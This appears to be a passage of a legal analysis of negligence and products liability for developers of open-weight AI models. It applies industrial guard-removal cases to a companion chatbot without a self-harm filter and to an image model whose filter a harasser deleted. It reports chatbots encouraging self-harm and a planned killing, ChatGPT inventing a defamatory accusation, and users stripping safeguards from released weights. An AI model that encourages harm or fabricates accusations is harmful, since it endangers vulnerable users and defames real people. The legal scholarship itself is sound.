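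The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972) is the classic case against the maker. John Bexiga Jr., an 18-year-old high school student, worked nights in a factory and had never used its ten-ton punch press before that evening. He placed metal discs under the ram by hand and pressed a pedal to lower it. After about 270 discs in 40 minutes, he reached back to straighten one just as his foot touched the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand. Havir had sold the press without a guard around the ram because trade custom left guards to buyers. Bexiga's expert accepted that this was the custom but testified that buyers "almost never" added them.

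The lower courts dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court held that it should have gone to a jury. The court refused to leave a critical step to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser", in a passage reproduced in Casebriefs' *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*. If a machine without a safety device poses an unreasonable risk, a jury may infer a defect unless the device would make the machine unusable for its intended purposes.

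The expert had compared a guardrail with a pair of buttons that the operator had to press with both hands. The guardrail had to suit the particular job and would have blocked a worker punching holes in a long pipe, while the buttons suited every normal job. A broad filter for violent or sexual content is like the guardrail, because a novelist and a children's tutor need different settings. A narrow filter for encouragement of self-harm is more like the buttons, since very few products have any use for what it blocks. A New Jersey court could therefore expect the developer to include the narrow filter and still leave the choice of a broad one to deployers.

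The leading case for the maker is the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), a decision of that state's highest court. A reversing school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's bus yard. Thomas, the bus maker, had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus went into reverse. The employer's president, Kevin Clifford, turned it down because "it screams" and the yard's neighbours were already complaining about noise. He told his drivers to use the horn instead. The court upheld a ruling that kept the missing alarm from the jury. Under its test, a maker is not liable for leaving a safety device optional if three conditions hold:

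- The buyer is thoroughly knowledgeable about the product and its use, and actually knows that the device is available.
- In some normal uses, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device in its own intended use.

In the app case, the engineer read the card, so the company knew that the filter existed. But the card said only that the model could "respond badly" to people in distress, so it is less clear that the company was thoroughly knowledgeable about the model. The defence is weaker still against a company whose engineer never opened the card. In a later case, New York courts found a factual dispute about whether an employer knew that a backup alarm was available for his truck, because he had testified that he "didn't know".

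The developer easily meets the condition about normal uses, because companies use chat models to write code and summarise contracts, and neither task requires a self-harm filter.

Whether the app company could weigh the risk is the hardest of the three to settle. It designed the app, chose its audience and held the conversations on its own servers, so it knew more about its subscribers than the developer could. But Clifford had more than 30 years in the business and knew how badly a reversing bus can hurt someone. The app company knew exactly what its servers cost but had no figure for the danger. The developer could have supplied one on the model card, so poor warnings also weaken the developer's defence on design. Clifford also used another precaution in place of the alarm, whereas the app company used no substitute.

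The plaintiff might add that the company was not itself at risk. New York's Court of Appeals rejected a similar argument in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019). Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days and died when a tree came through the open front of the cab. The manufacturer sold an enclosure for $800 to $1,000, but the rental centre had not bought it for this $22,000 machine. A lower court held that *Scarangella* could never protect a maker that sold to a rental company, partly because the buyer would not be the driver. The Court of Appeals disagreed and ordered a new trial. A rental company may know its customers' needs and has a financial reason to care about their safety because they can sue it, and the same is true of an app company.

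Judge Rivera, dissenting, would have limited the exception to cases where the user, or someone with control over how people used the product, knew enough to weigh the risks. The app company might satisfy even her test, because every conversation with the chatbot took place on the company's own servers, whereas a rented loader leaves the shop.

DiFiore was also concerned about cost. The loader took up to 150 attachments, and under the plaintiff's theory every rented machine would have needed every safety device for all of them. The developer of a general-purpose model can make a similar argument about filters. The argument is a good reason not to require a filter for every conceivable use, but a weak reason to omit a filter the developer had already built for a use it expected.

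An older New York decision, *Elizabeth R. Biss, as Executrix of Robert A. Biss, Deceased*, favours suppliers more. A loader came without a structure to protect the driver in a rollover. The court held that the suppliers had met their design duty once they told the buyer that a suitable structure, made by another company, was available. On that reasoning, a link to somebody else's filter might be enough. The developer in the app case has a real defence in New York and a much weaker one in New Jersey.

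### When someone removes the guard

The image model in the bystander case came with its filter, and the user deleted it. New York law is very favourable to makers in this position. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (Cooke, 1980), a plastic-moulding machine had a gate that kept the operator's hands away from the closing moulds. The buyer wanted to mould beads onto a continuous cord, so it cut a hole about 6 by 14 inches in the gate. The machine caught the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there three weeks.

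Reed-Prentice knew about the hole, since its representatives had seen the same alteration on two identical machines and the company had written to the buyer to complain. The court still overturned Robinson's verdict. It held that a maker must sell a product that is safe at the time of sale, but need not design one "whose safety features may not be circumvented", even if the circumvention is foreseeable.

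Fuchsberg, dissenting in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.*, thought the manufacturer was plainly negligent. Two-hand controls costing $200, or a different gate costing $400 to $500, would have made a $28,000 machine safe for moulding beads, and the buyer had asked for a solution several times. His opinion seems more persuasive than the majority's on those facts, but the bystander case is very different because the developer never dealt with the harasser and could not have made harassment safe.

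People with the right skills can remove or weaken the safeguards in published weights. If that alone made a model defective, every open release would be defective, and *Robinson* suggests that New York courts would not adopt that rule.

The rule has an exception that could matter for open models. According to a short restatement of the law by New York Courts, a maker is still responsible if it purposely built the product to "permit or encourage" use without the safety feature. Developers of open weights advertise the freedom to alter them, and NVIDIA's October 2025 licence lets users remove a guardrail if they replace it with a similar one. A plaintiff could argue that such a model is made to run without its safeguards. The image developer would answer that permission to adapt a model does not include permission to remove its protections, and that its licence banned the use in question. Winston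 & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a later claim that failed because nothing showed that the maker intended its grinder to run without the guard.

A jury might judge a maker's intentions partly by how hard the product's guard was to remove. In Compliance notes that an injured person can argue that a removable guard should have been permanent, or at least difficult to take off. Someone harmed by an AI model could make the same argument about an image filter that can be removed with a few lines of code.

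A maker can also lose its protection if the guard it supplied was defective. New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* reports a case about a post-hole digger whose owner had removed a plastic shield. The maker could not end the case early, because there was evidence that the owner had removed the shield because it was defective. Honest users might likewise delete an image filter that kept blocking swimwear and Renaissance paintings. This argument would not help the neighbour, since her harasser deleted the filter to make the kind of image it was meant to block.

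A warning claim may survive even when *Robinson* defeats a design claim. Luis Liriano was 17 and a week into his job at a grocery store when a meat grinder caught his hand. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, attached with three rivets according to Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, but the store had removed it. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a maker that need not design against later alterations may still have to warn about them, because the reasons for limiting a maker's duty are weaker when the duty is only to warn.

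In 1999 the Second Circuit upheld the verdict against Hobart in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, although the jury had assigned 95% of the two companies' liability to the store. Most people know that meat grinders are dangerous, but a new worker may not know that guards exist and that he can ask for one. The court compared a road sign that says a hill is steep, which drivers can see for themselves, with one that also points to a flatter route.

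Bowbeer, then a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran objected that the court had cited no earlier decision for this duty. They also noted that Liriano could not read English, which raises serious doubt about whether a label would have saved his hand but doesn't make the duty unreasonable. A subscriber to a companion app is in much the same position as a new worker at the grinder. Most people have heard that chatbots can go wrong, but few subscribers know that the model is supposed to run with a filter. The developer could train the model to mention the need for a filter when a conversation turns to self-harm.

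### What the developer could have done instead

In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective has to identify a reasonable alternative. For an open model, the alternatives range from changing the training data to not publishing the weights.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is attractive because it leaves no safeguard for users to switch off. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological weapons removed. A list of key terms flagged suspect documents, which a trained classifier then assessed. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects.

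The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had failed more than ten times sooner. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon.

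The study is good evidence for a plaintiff whose injury depended on specialised facts, but it is of little use in the app case. Encouraging a depressed person to self-harm takes no specialised knowledge, and a developer that deleted every text about suicide from the training data would also delete what the model needs to respond well. Filtering training data is more promising for the image model, because a model that has seen few nude photographs is worse at producing them, even if someone deletes a separate filter. Courts judge a design as of the day the product left its maker, and a developer can't filter the data of a model it has already trained without starting again. The 2025 results are therefore stronger evidence against the developers of models trained since then.

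In the app case, the best alternative is to ship the model with the filter switched on, so that a deployer has to act to turn it off. Many small companies would probably leave it on. Deployers who want an unfiltered model could still have one, which matters because the court in *Scarangella* treated the range of consumer choice as a relevant factor. The developer's legal position would also improve, because a company that turned the filter off would have removed a guard, as in *Robinson*, instead of declining an option. The developer would then no longer have to satisfy the three conditions in *Scarangella*.

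In a staged release, the developer watches how people use the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Mistral waited three weeks to do so with Large 4. That is long enough to find many faults, but the harmful exchange in the app case came after two months of nightly conversations. A developer that expects people to use its model in companion apps would need a longer trial or good simulations.

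Permanent hosted access would probably have protected both victims better than any of these measures. The developer could have run the self-harm filter itself and blocked the harasser's requests. But hosted access would also have meant no open release at all, and products liability is hard to apply to a claim that a product should not have been released. American courts have mostly refused to hold that a whole category of products, such as alcohol or handguns, is defective because the public would be safer without it. The developer would argue that a hosted model is a different product. A plaintiff in New York could cite the standard jury instruction, which DiFiore quotes. It covers a product that a reasonable person, knowing the danger, would conclude "should not have been marketed in that condition". A negligence claim avoids the difficulty because publishing weights is conduct, and a jury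 can decide whether it was careless.

Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, plaintiffs would sometimes not have to identify a safer alternative. If a model behaved much as a person committing an intentional wrong would, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A chatbot that urges a depressed user to self-harm might qualify, but an image model that follows a harasser's instructions probably would not.

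### Weighing a filter and weighing a release

The usual test of whether an alternative was reasonable compares its burden with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which Fuchsberg cited in his dissent. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but the formula shows which facts matter. The figures that follow are invented.

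Suppose a million people regularly use companion apps built on the model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a serious injury that the model helps cause. The expected number of injuries is ten a year. If each injury does $2 million of harm, the expected harm is $20 million a year. A filter that is on by default prevents only six of the ten injuries, because it misses some dangerous exchanges and some companies turn it off. It therefore prevents $12 million of harm a year.

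The filter costs $200,000 in engineering and $800,000 in extra computing. Slower replies and mistakenly blocked harmless conversations cost another $3 million. The total burden is $4 million, a third of the harm prevented, so a reasonable developer would turn the filter on. The estimates could be badly wrong without changing this conclusion, because the filter is worth its cost if it prevents more than two injuries a year.

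Whether to withhold the weights is a much closer question. Suppose that people use the image model to harass 500 victims a year, each of whom loses $100,000, and that offering only hosted access would prevent all of this harm, which totals $50 million a year. If the developer would lose only $4 million in income by withholding the weights, doing so looks like an easy choice.

That calculation leaves out the benefits to everyone else. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine its weights and find faults that its developer missed. A small firm can adapt it and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. New York jurors may count such benefits, because the factors DiFiore lists include a product's utility to the public as a whole. Suppose open release provides $30 million a year more in such benefits than hosted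 access would.

The calculation also leaves out other open models. If 80% of the harassers would have used another one, withholding this model would prevent only $10 million of harm. People who study open models call this remainder the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools make possible. OpenAI estimated this risk when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

| What the jury counts | Burden of withholding | Harm prevented | Reasonable choice |
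|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost income; all misuse | $4 million | $50 million | Withhold |
| Benefits to others as well; all misuse | $34 million | $50 million | Withhold |
| Developer's lost income; marginal risk only | $4 million | $10 million | Withhold |
| Benefits to others as well; marginal risk only | $34 million | $10 million | Release |

In this example, the developer needs both arguments to justify the release, but they conflict. If harassers can easily switch to another open model, so can many hospitals and small firms. If 80% of the public benefit is available elsewhere, the benefit lost by withholding this model falls to $6 million, the total burden is $10 million, and the two sides are equal. A developer cannot fairly claim that honest users need its model while harassers can easily replace it, though honest users may care more about having the best model than harassers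 do.

The marginal-risk argument is weakest for the first open model that can do something dangerous, because there is nothing to compare it with. The argument becomes easier to make with every release. If each developer can point to the others, nobody is responsible for the overall level of danger. The New Jersey Supreme Court did not accept a similar defence for Havir, which had followed the custom of its trade by selling presses without guards.

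A short delay is much easier to justify than a permanent refusal to release the weights. On the same figures, a three-week delay could cost at most about $2 million (3/52 of $34 million). It would be worth it if testing led to a fix that spared 20 victims. Because the developer can't recall the weights after release, a fix made beforehand protects people for as long as copies of the model circulate.

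The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether developers release models at all. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it gives more weight than strict liability to the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. A developer that had to pay for all harm from misuse, however careful it had been, would compare its $4 million of income with damages of up to $50 million and decide not to release the weights. It would have no financial reason to consider the $30 million that other people would lose as a result.

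Real cases will lack most of these numbers, and often only the developer can produce them before release. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If a developer has measured how often its model encourages self-harm, the plaintiff can use the result as a value for P. A developer that never measured it can say that the risk was uncertain. A court can reduce this advantage of not testing by treating the failure to run a cheap and obvious test as careless in itself.

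## How misuse by others and shared fault affect the developer's liability

Even if a court finds that the developer was careless, either because its model card was too mild or because it shipped the model with the filter switched off, the injured person must still prove that this carelessness caused the injury. The developer will blame someone else, and in both hypothetical cases it plausibly can, because the app company ignored its advice and the harasser broke its licence.

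### Whether more care would have prevented the injury

Courts begin with factual causation. Under the usual but-for test, the plaintiff must show that the injury would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. The subscriber was severely depressed before opening the app, so the developer will argue that the injury would have happened anyway.

The chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English criminal case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. When he told a companion chatbot about the plan, it replied, "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. A civil jury could likewise find that depression and a chatbot both contributed to an injury, though it would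 also have to decide whether the depression alone would have caused it.

The plaintiff must then connect the injury to what the developer did wrong. If the developer carelessly skipped a round of tests, for example, the plaintiff must show that those tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would have fixed it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that victims will struggle to prove this, because nobody can trace a fault through a model's inner workings, and that developers should therefore be strictly liable. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary standard would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs, especially if the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the judge or jury deciding the facts may infer causation when an act was negligent because it made a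 certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened. In a 1962 shipping case, a captain chose not to search for a crew member who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court awarded full damages, even though a search might easily have failed.

This leniency would help the subscriber, because leaving a self-harm filter off makes this kind of harmful exchange more likely, and one took place. The developer's best answer is that the company would have switched the filter off anyway to speed up its replies. The engineer's testimony on that point could decide the design claim.

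### Presuming that people heed warnings

A warning claim raises the same difficulty, because the plaintiff has to prove how someone would have reacted to an adequate warning that was never given. Some courts help by applying a "heeding presumption", under which they assume the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products, Inc.* (1985) is a good guide to the app case because a professional received the warning and her customer was hurt. Delavell Thrower, a licensed beautician, gave Joyce Payne a permanent wave with a product that Soft Sheen distributed only through beauticians. Payne suffered a second-degree burn on her back, probably from an ammonia compound that ran into her blouse. Soft Sheen mentioned the compound and the risk of burns only in small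 print at the end of its manual. It gave much fuller precautions for a second, milder chemical, and added, "The patron's safety is your responsibility."

The trial judge ended the case in Soft Sheen's favour, but the appeals court reversed that decision. The appeals court thought that requiring Payne to prove the poor warning had caused her injury would impose "an impossible burden" and leave the jury to speculate, so it presumed that a user would have read an adequate warning. Soft Sheen's statement about responsibility, which closely resembles NVIDIA's statement that users are responsible for implementing guardrails, did not prevent a new trial.

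Courts elsewhere are divided over the heeding presumption, which assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning. Hoffman (2017) explains that courts created it by inverting comment j, the old rule that a seller may assume people heed its warnings, which the 1998 products Restatement omits. A state-by-state survey by Bexis (2014) reports that a plaintiff in Alabama needs substantial evidence that the user would have read and heeded an adequate warning. Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case* reports that California has not extended the presumption to plaintiffs either. Montana's highest court rejected it because people often ignore warnings. These differences matter because, as *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina* observes, the side with the burden of proof often loses.

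Bloomberg (2012) describes two common ways a defendant can rebut the presumption, which are to show that the plaintiff read no warnings or that the plaintiff disregarded them. In one case, a worker admitted that he had not read the label on any cleaning product in three years on the job. In another, a man was injured after swallowing baking soda for a stomach complaint. According to LexPlug's *Graves v. Church & Dwight Co., Inc*, the manufacturer rebutted the presumption partly by pointing out that the man smoked heavily despite the warnings on cigarette packs. The jury then had to decide causation without the presumption.

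This kind of rebuttal seems easy to make against the app company. Its engineer read the advice to run a filter, but the company left the filter out to save money and time. The developer will argue that a company that ignored one sentence of advice would also have ignored a longer warning.

But the company ignored only a mild warning, that the model could "respond badly". A manager who won't slow down an app to prevent clumsy replies might slow it down after reading how often the model encourages self-harm. In a footnote, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals quoted an Indiana decision that makes a similar point: if a manufacturer fails to convey urgency, a jury may find it foreseeable that the warning would be ignored. The plaintiff should therefore look for evidence of how the company responded to better warnings. If it promptly fixed a payment fault after a supplier told it how many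 customers were affected, a jury might believe that figures would have persuaded it here too. If the card had already contained the figures, the warning claim would probably fail, leaving the plaintiff to rely on the design claim.

A deployer's failure to read the model card might not protect the developer from liability. In *East Penn Manufacturing Co. v. Pineda* (1990), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld a verdict against a battery maker even though the injured man had not read the label. The court also rejected East Penn's objection that another company, which knew the dangers equally well, had relabelled the battery and sold it as its own. The developer of an original model could raise the same objection about a derivative model, but it might also fail in the District of Columbia.

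### When someone else's act excuses the developer

Even if the developer's carelessness was a factual cause of the harm, a later act may count as a superseding cause and relieve the developer of liability. This defence fits common sense. In *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, Robertson compares legal doubts about negligence claims over other people's crimes with what an ordinary person might say, which is that the mugger should be held responsible, not the more remote defendant who was merely negligent. Robertson notes that defendants typically combine this defence with the argument that they had no duty to protect anyone from the mugger.

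Another person's ordinary carelessness seldom excuses a defendant. In *McEvoy v. American Pool Corp.*, the Supreme Court of California relied on section 447 of the first Restatement of Torts, under which another person's negligence is not a superseding cause if the defendant should have realised that someone might act that way. The court in *Payne* similarly left it to a jury to decide whether Soft Sheen could have foreseen that a beautician would let the solution run down a customer's back.

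A developer that publishes a filter separately from its model can foresee that some companies will skip it, so the app company's decision to do so probably doesn't excuse the developer. Carelessness that is harder to predict might excuse it. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights to build a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, fine-tunes them negligently and misdiagnoses a patient. Ramakrishnan doubts any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to suspect the university would be careless.

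It is harder to hold a defendant liable for other people's crimes and deliberate wrongs, but section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, quoted by the Michigan Supreme Court in *Johnston v. Harris*, allows it in some cases. If a defendant's conduct is negligent because someone is likely to act in a particular way, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is criminal. For example, a burglary does not excuse a security guard who slept through it, because the guard's job was to prevent burglary.

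In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida applied related reasoning to duty. Robert Stevens died after inhaling anthrax mailed to his workplace in 2001. His widow sued the federal government and a private laboratory, alleging that the anthrax came from one of them and that samples had been missing from an army laboratory since 1992. The defendants argued that they had no duty to control an unknown criminal. The court rejected that argument, stressing that potential victims could hardly protect themselves "once this substance is at large".

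The neighbour in the bystander case could not protect herself either, once the image model was public. But *Stevens* established only that a duty existed. Three years later, the United States (2011) was still asking the trial court to dismiss the case, partly because the government disputed factual causation.

Section 449 also does not create a duty where none exists. In *Richards v. Stanley*, a woman left her key in a parked car, and a thief took the car and injured someone with it. The Supreme Court of California accepted that the theft would not excuse her carelessness towards her own and her husband's property, but held that she owed the injured stranger no duty to keep the car from a thief who might drive badly.

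Other courts have sided with makers and sellers. The victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, whose product-defect claim failed, also sued the fertiliser maker ICI for negligence. ICI argued that the mere potential for misuse does not make a crime reasonably foreseeable (US District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc*, 1996). According to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, the appeals court agreed that the bombing was a supervening cause, Oklahoma's term for a superseding cause. The Tenth Circuit (2000) later described the state's test: the intervening act must be independent of the original carelessness, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable.

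The Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief supporting ICI. Its *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1997) describes a rule that manufacturers are not liable, under most circumstances, when criminals use their products to injure people. That description is too broad, because under the test a foreseeable crime does not break the chain of causation.

In *Grunow*, a student shot and killed a teacher, whose widow sued the gun's distributor. Florida's District Court of Appeal held that the distributor had no duty of reasonable care in distributing a non-defective gun, even if it could have added safety features. Image models resemble guns more than anthrax in that many people get them lawfully and use them without harming anyone.

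### Warnings that name the misuse

ICI could plausibly say that it had not expected a bombing. The image model's developer cannot say the same about sexual images of real people, because forbidding them in its licence shows that it foresaw them. In the District of Columbia, the developer would also lose the defence that the product was misused, since the court in *Payne* defined misuse as a use the defendant could not reasonably foresee.

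In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly take developers' disclaimers of liability for later modifications as a sign that developers worry about those modifications. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's records of known risks can expose it to punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, even if the company also cites those records as proof of its care.

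Developers would be wrong to respond by saying less about the risks. Under sections 447 and 449, courts consider what a defendant should have realised as well as what it wrote down, and any image developer should realise that some people will make sexual images of acquaintances. Omitting a warning about a well-known misuse therefore helps the developer very little. Hiding an obscure danger that only its own tests revealed might help it more, but the missing warning could itself be the basis of a claim.

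Foreseeing a misuse does not automatically make a developer liable for it. Ramakrishnan cites a Restatement comment that car dealers can predict that some customers will drive badly but have no duty to check that customers hold a driving licence. The plaintiff must still identify a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. A ban on misuse in the model's licence is weak evidence that the developer did enough, because the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to obey. Advice to run a filter is better evidence, because most companies that read it don't want to hurt their customers.

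### Showing which model caused the harm

Victims of misuse may never get to make these arguments, because they must first identify the model that was used. In Ramakrishnan's example of a cyberattack, the developer's logs may show that the attacker used a hosted model, but if the attacker ran open weights on a private machine, the victims will often be unable to prove which model it was. This gives developers a legal incentive to release open weights, even though doing so is riskier than hosting the model.

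Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court may find it careless to choose open release without a good reason. Strict liability does not offset it. The offset from negligence law seems weaker than Ramakrishnan suggests, because a victim who cannot name the model usually cannot sue its developer, and so never gets to argue that the release was careless.

Consistent with this account, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models, and suggest that one reason may be the difficulty of proving a causal link. Another explanation could be that the models cause little harm, though the many reports of sexual deepfakes make that hard to believe of image models.

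Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs who could not identify a manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, to recover damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares. This approach would work poorly for open models because image models differ in their safeguards and training data, whereas different companies sold DES as essentially the same drug. Nobody has reliable market shares for models running on private machines, and download counts are a poor substitute.

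The subscriber has much less trouble, because the app company kept the conversations and knows which model it used. But the subscriber's lawyer should ask for those records early, since a company that is running out of money may stop paying for its servers.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

So far the law has allowed several people to share blame. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, proposes dividing it according to what each party controls. He would hold model developers responsible for training, testing and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. The Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website that runs on its code, but it should answer for how it handles reports of security faults, which it does control.

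In the app case, the principle places responsibility mainly on the company. It chose to sell companionship, left out the filter and never looked at conversations that only it could see. The developer controlled the model's training, the wording of the card and the filter's default setting. Buytaert's approach is much less favorable to developers than that of Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should bear no liability for misuse indefensible.

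Critics of open release can use the same principle against the developer, because publishing the weights is the developer's own decision and gives up control that nobody else can recover. Buytaert partly agrees, conceding that if a model greatly lowered the barriers to catastrophe, nobody might have meaningful control after its release. By catastrophe, Buytaert means mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse.

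That limit makes sense for Buytaert's main question, which is when a government should block a release, but it is less convincing as a limit on compensation. In the neighbour's case, once the model was released, only the harasser could have stopped the images from being made. A developer should not escape responsibility for releasing a model merely because the release took away its control. The neighbour would still have to show that the release was unreasonable, and the benefits of open release to everyone else would weigh against her claim.

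Williams and colleagues write that a company that adapts a model may not know how the original developer trained it, and that the original developer can't predict every modification. An adapter with access to the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its changes than one that can only fine-tune a hosted model. They expect governments will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, and may also need to regulate adapters that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

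On this analysis, the developer is best placed to prevent faults that appear in the unaltered model, because it can correct them once for everyone. The adapter is best placed to test its own changes, and the app company is best placed to monitor effects on its customers. A warning is most useful where one of them knows about a danger that another can prevent, as in the app case, where the developer knew of the danger.

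### Dividing the subscriber's damages

Suppose the subscriber's damages total $1 million, with $600,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The jury finds both companies negligent and assigns 75% of the fault to the app company, 25% to the developer, and none to the subscriber, who was severely ill. Real juries' divisions of fault vary widely. In the asbestos case the supplier's share was 18%, and the maker of the meat grinder bore 5% of the two companies' liability.

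If both companies can pay, the developer ends up paying $250,000 under either several or joint liability. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint liability, the subscriber can collect the full $1 million from either company, but a company that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other.

The rules produce very different results if the app company is insolvent. Under several liability, the subscriber collects $250,000 from the developer and loses the other $750,000. Under joint liability, the developer pays the full $1 million, and both its right to recover $750,000 from the app company and any promise in the licence to cover its losses are worthless. Some states mix the two rules. California, for example, generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

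The table shows what the developer pays when the app company has no money. In the second row, the developer had published failure rates for self-harm, and the jury blamed it only for leaving the filter off by default.

| Developer's share of fault | Several liability | Joint liability | Joint for economic losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, with the mild warning | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
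| 10%, with the specific warning | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $640,000 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The better warning saves the developer $150,000 under several liability, but nothing under full joint liability unless it leads the jury to clear the developer completely. In a joint-liability state, a developer whose model attracts start-ups with little money therefore has more reason to switch the filter on than to improve the warning. A better warning may still save more than it costs if the app company follows it and nobody gets hurt.

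In the app case, the developer would probably bear a minority of the fault in a state with the heeding presumption. In a state without it, the warning claim would depend on evidence of how the company made its decision, and the design claim would be safer.

### The neighbour's claim

The neighbour's prospects are much worse. Suppose she lost $100,000. The person who harassed her would owe all of it, but she can't find them. If she sues the developer, she must first prove that its model produced the images, which is hard because the harasser ran an altered copy at home. Her losses are emotional and financial, and many courts recognise no duty of care for such losses. In New York, the developer could also argue that someone had removed a filter it supplied.

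The warning hardly affects the outcome. The licence shows that the developer foresaw this misuse, which makes it harder to call the harassment a superseding cause. But no rewording of the warning would have stopped the harasser, so the victim could not show that a failure to warn caused her injury. Her best argument would be that the developer was negligent in training the model on nude photographs or in releasing it.

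If a jury accepted that argument, it might assign 95% of the fault to the harasser and 5% to the developer. In a state that applies several liability and lets juries assign fault to an unidentified person, the victim would collect $5,000 of her $100,000 in damages. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportioning liability, by contrast, a defendant that negligently failed to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional harm must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The developer would then owe the full $100,000.

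She would probably never reach that stage and would most likely recover nothing from the developer. Criminal law offers little more. Krook proposes offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, but a prosecutor would still have to find out who deleted the filter.

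## How courts have treated warnings by AI companies so far

No court appears to have ruled on a claim like the subscriber's or the neighbour's against a developer that published its model's weights. Courts have begun to rule on warnings that companies attach to AI systems they run themselves, and most of those cases concern false statements by chatbots. Warnings have helped companies most when the person who read the false statement had also read the warning, and when nobody lost anything.

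### Readers who had seen the warning

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. As Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, she gave three independent reasons.

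Cason's first reason depended heavily on warnings. She concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the answer without checking it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and OpenAI had repeatedly shown him notices saying so. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

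The other two reasons concerned fault and damage. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason on both. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, but argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would invent facts. Cason replied that this rule would make a developer liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Cason found none, and she counted OpenAI's warnings to users among its efforts to deal with errors. Walters also admitted he had suffered no actual loss.

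The ruling on fault could help developers of open weights somewhat. If other courts follow it, admitting on a model card that a model makes mistakes does not by itself show that the developer was careless to publish it. But Cason, a Georgia trial judge, was applying defamation law rather than the rules for bodily injury, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

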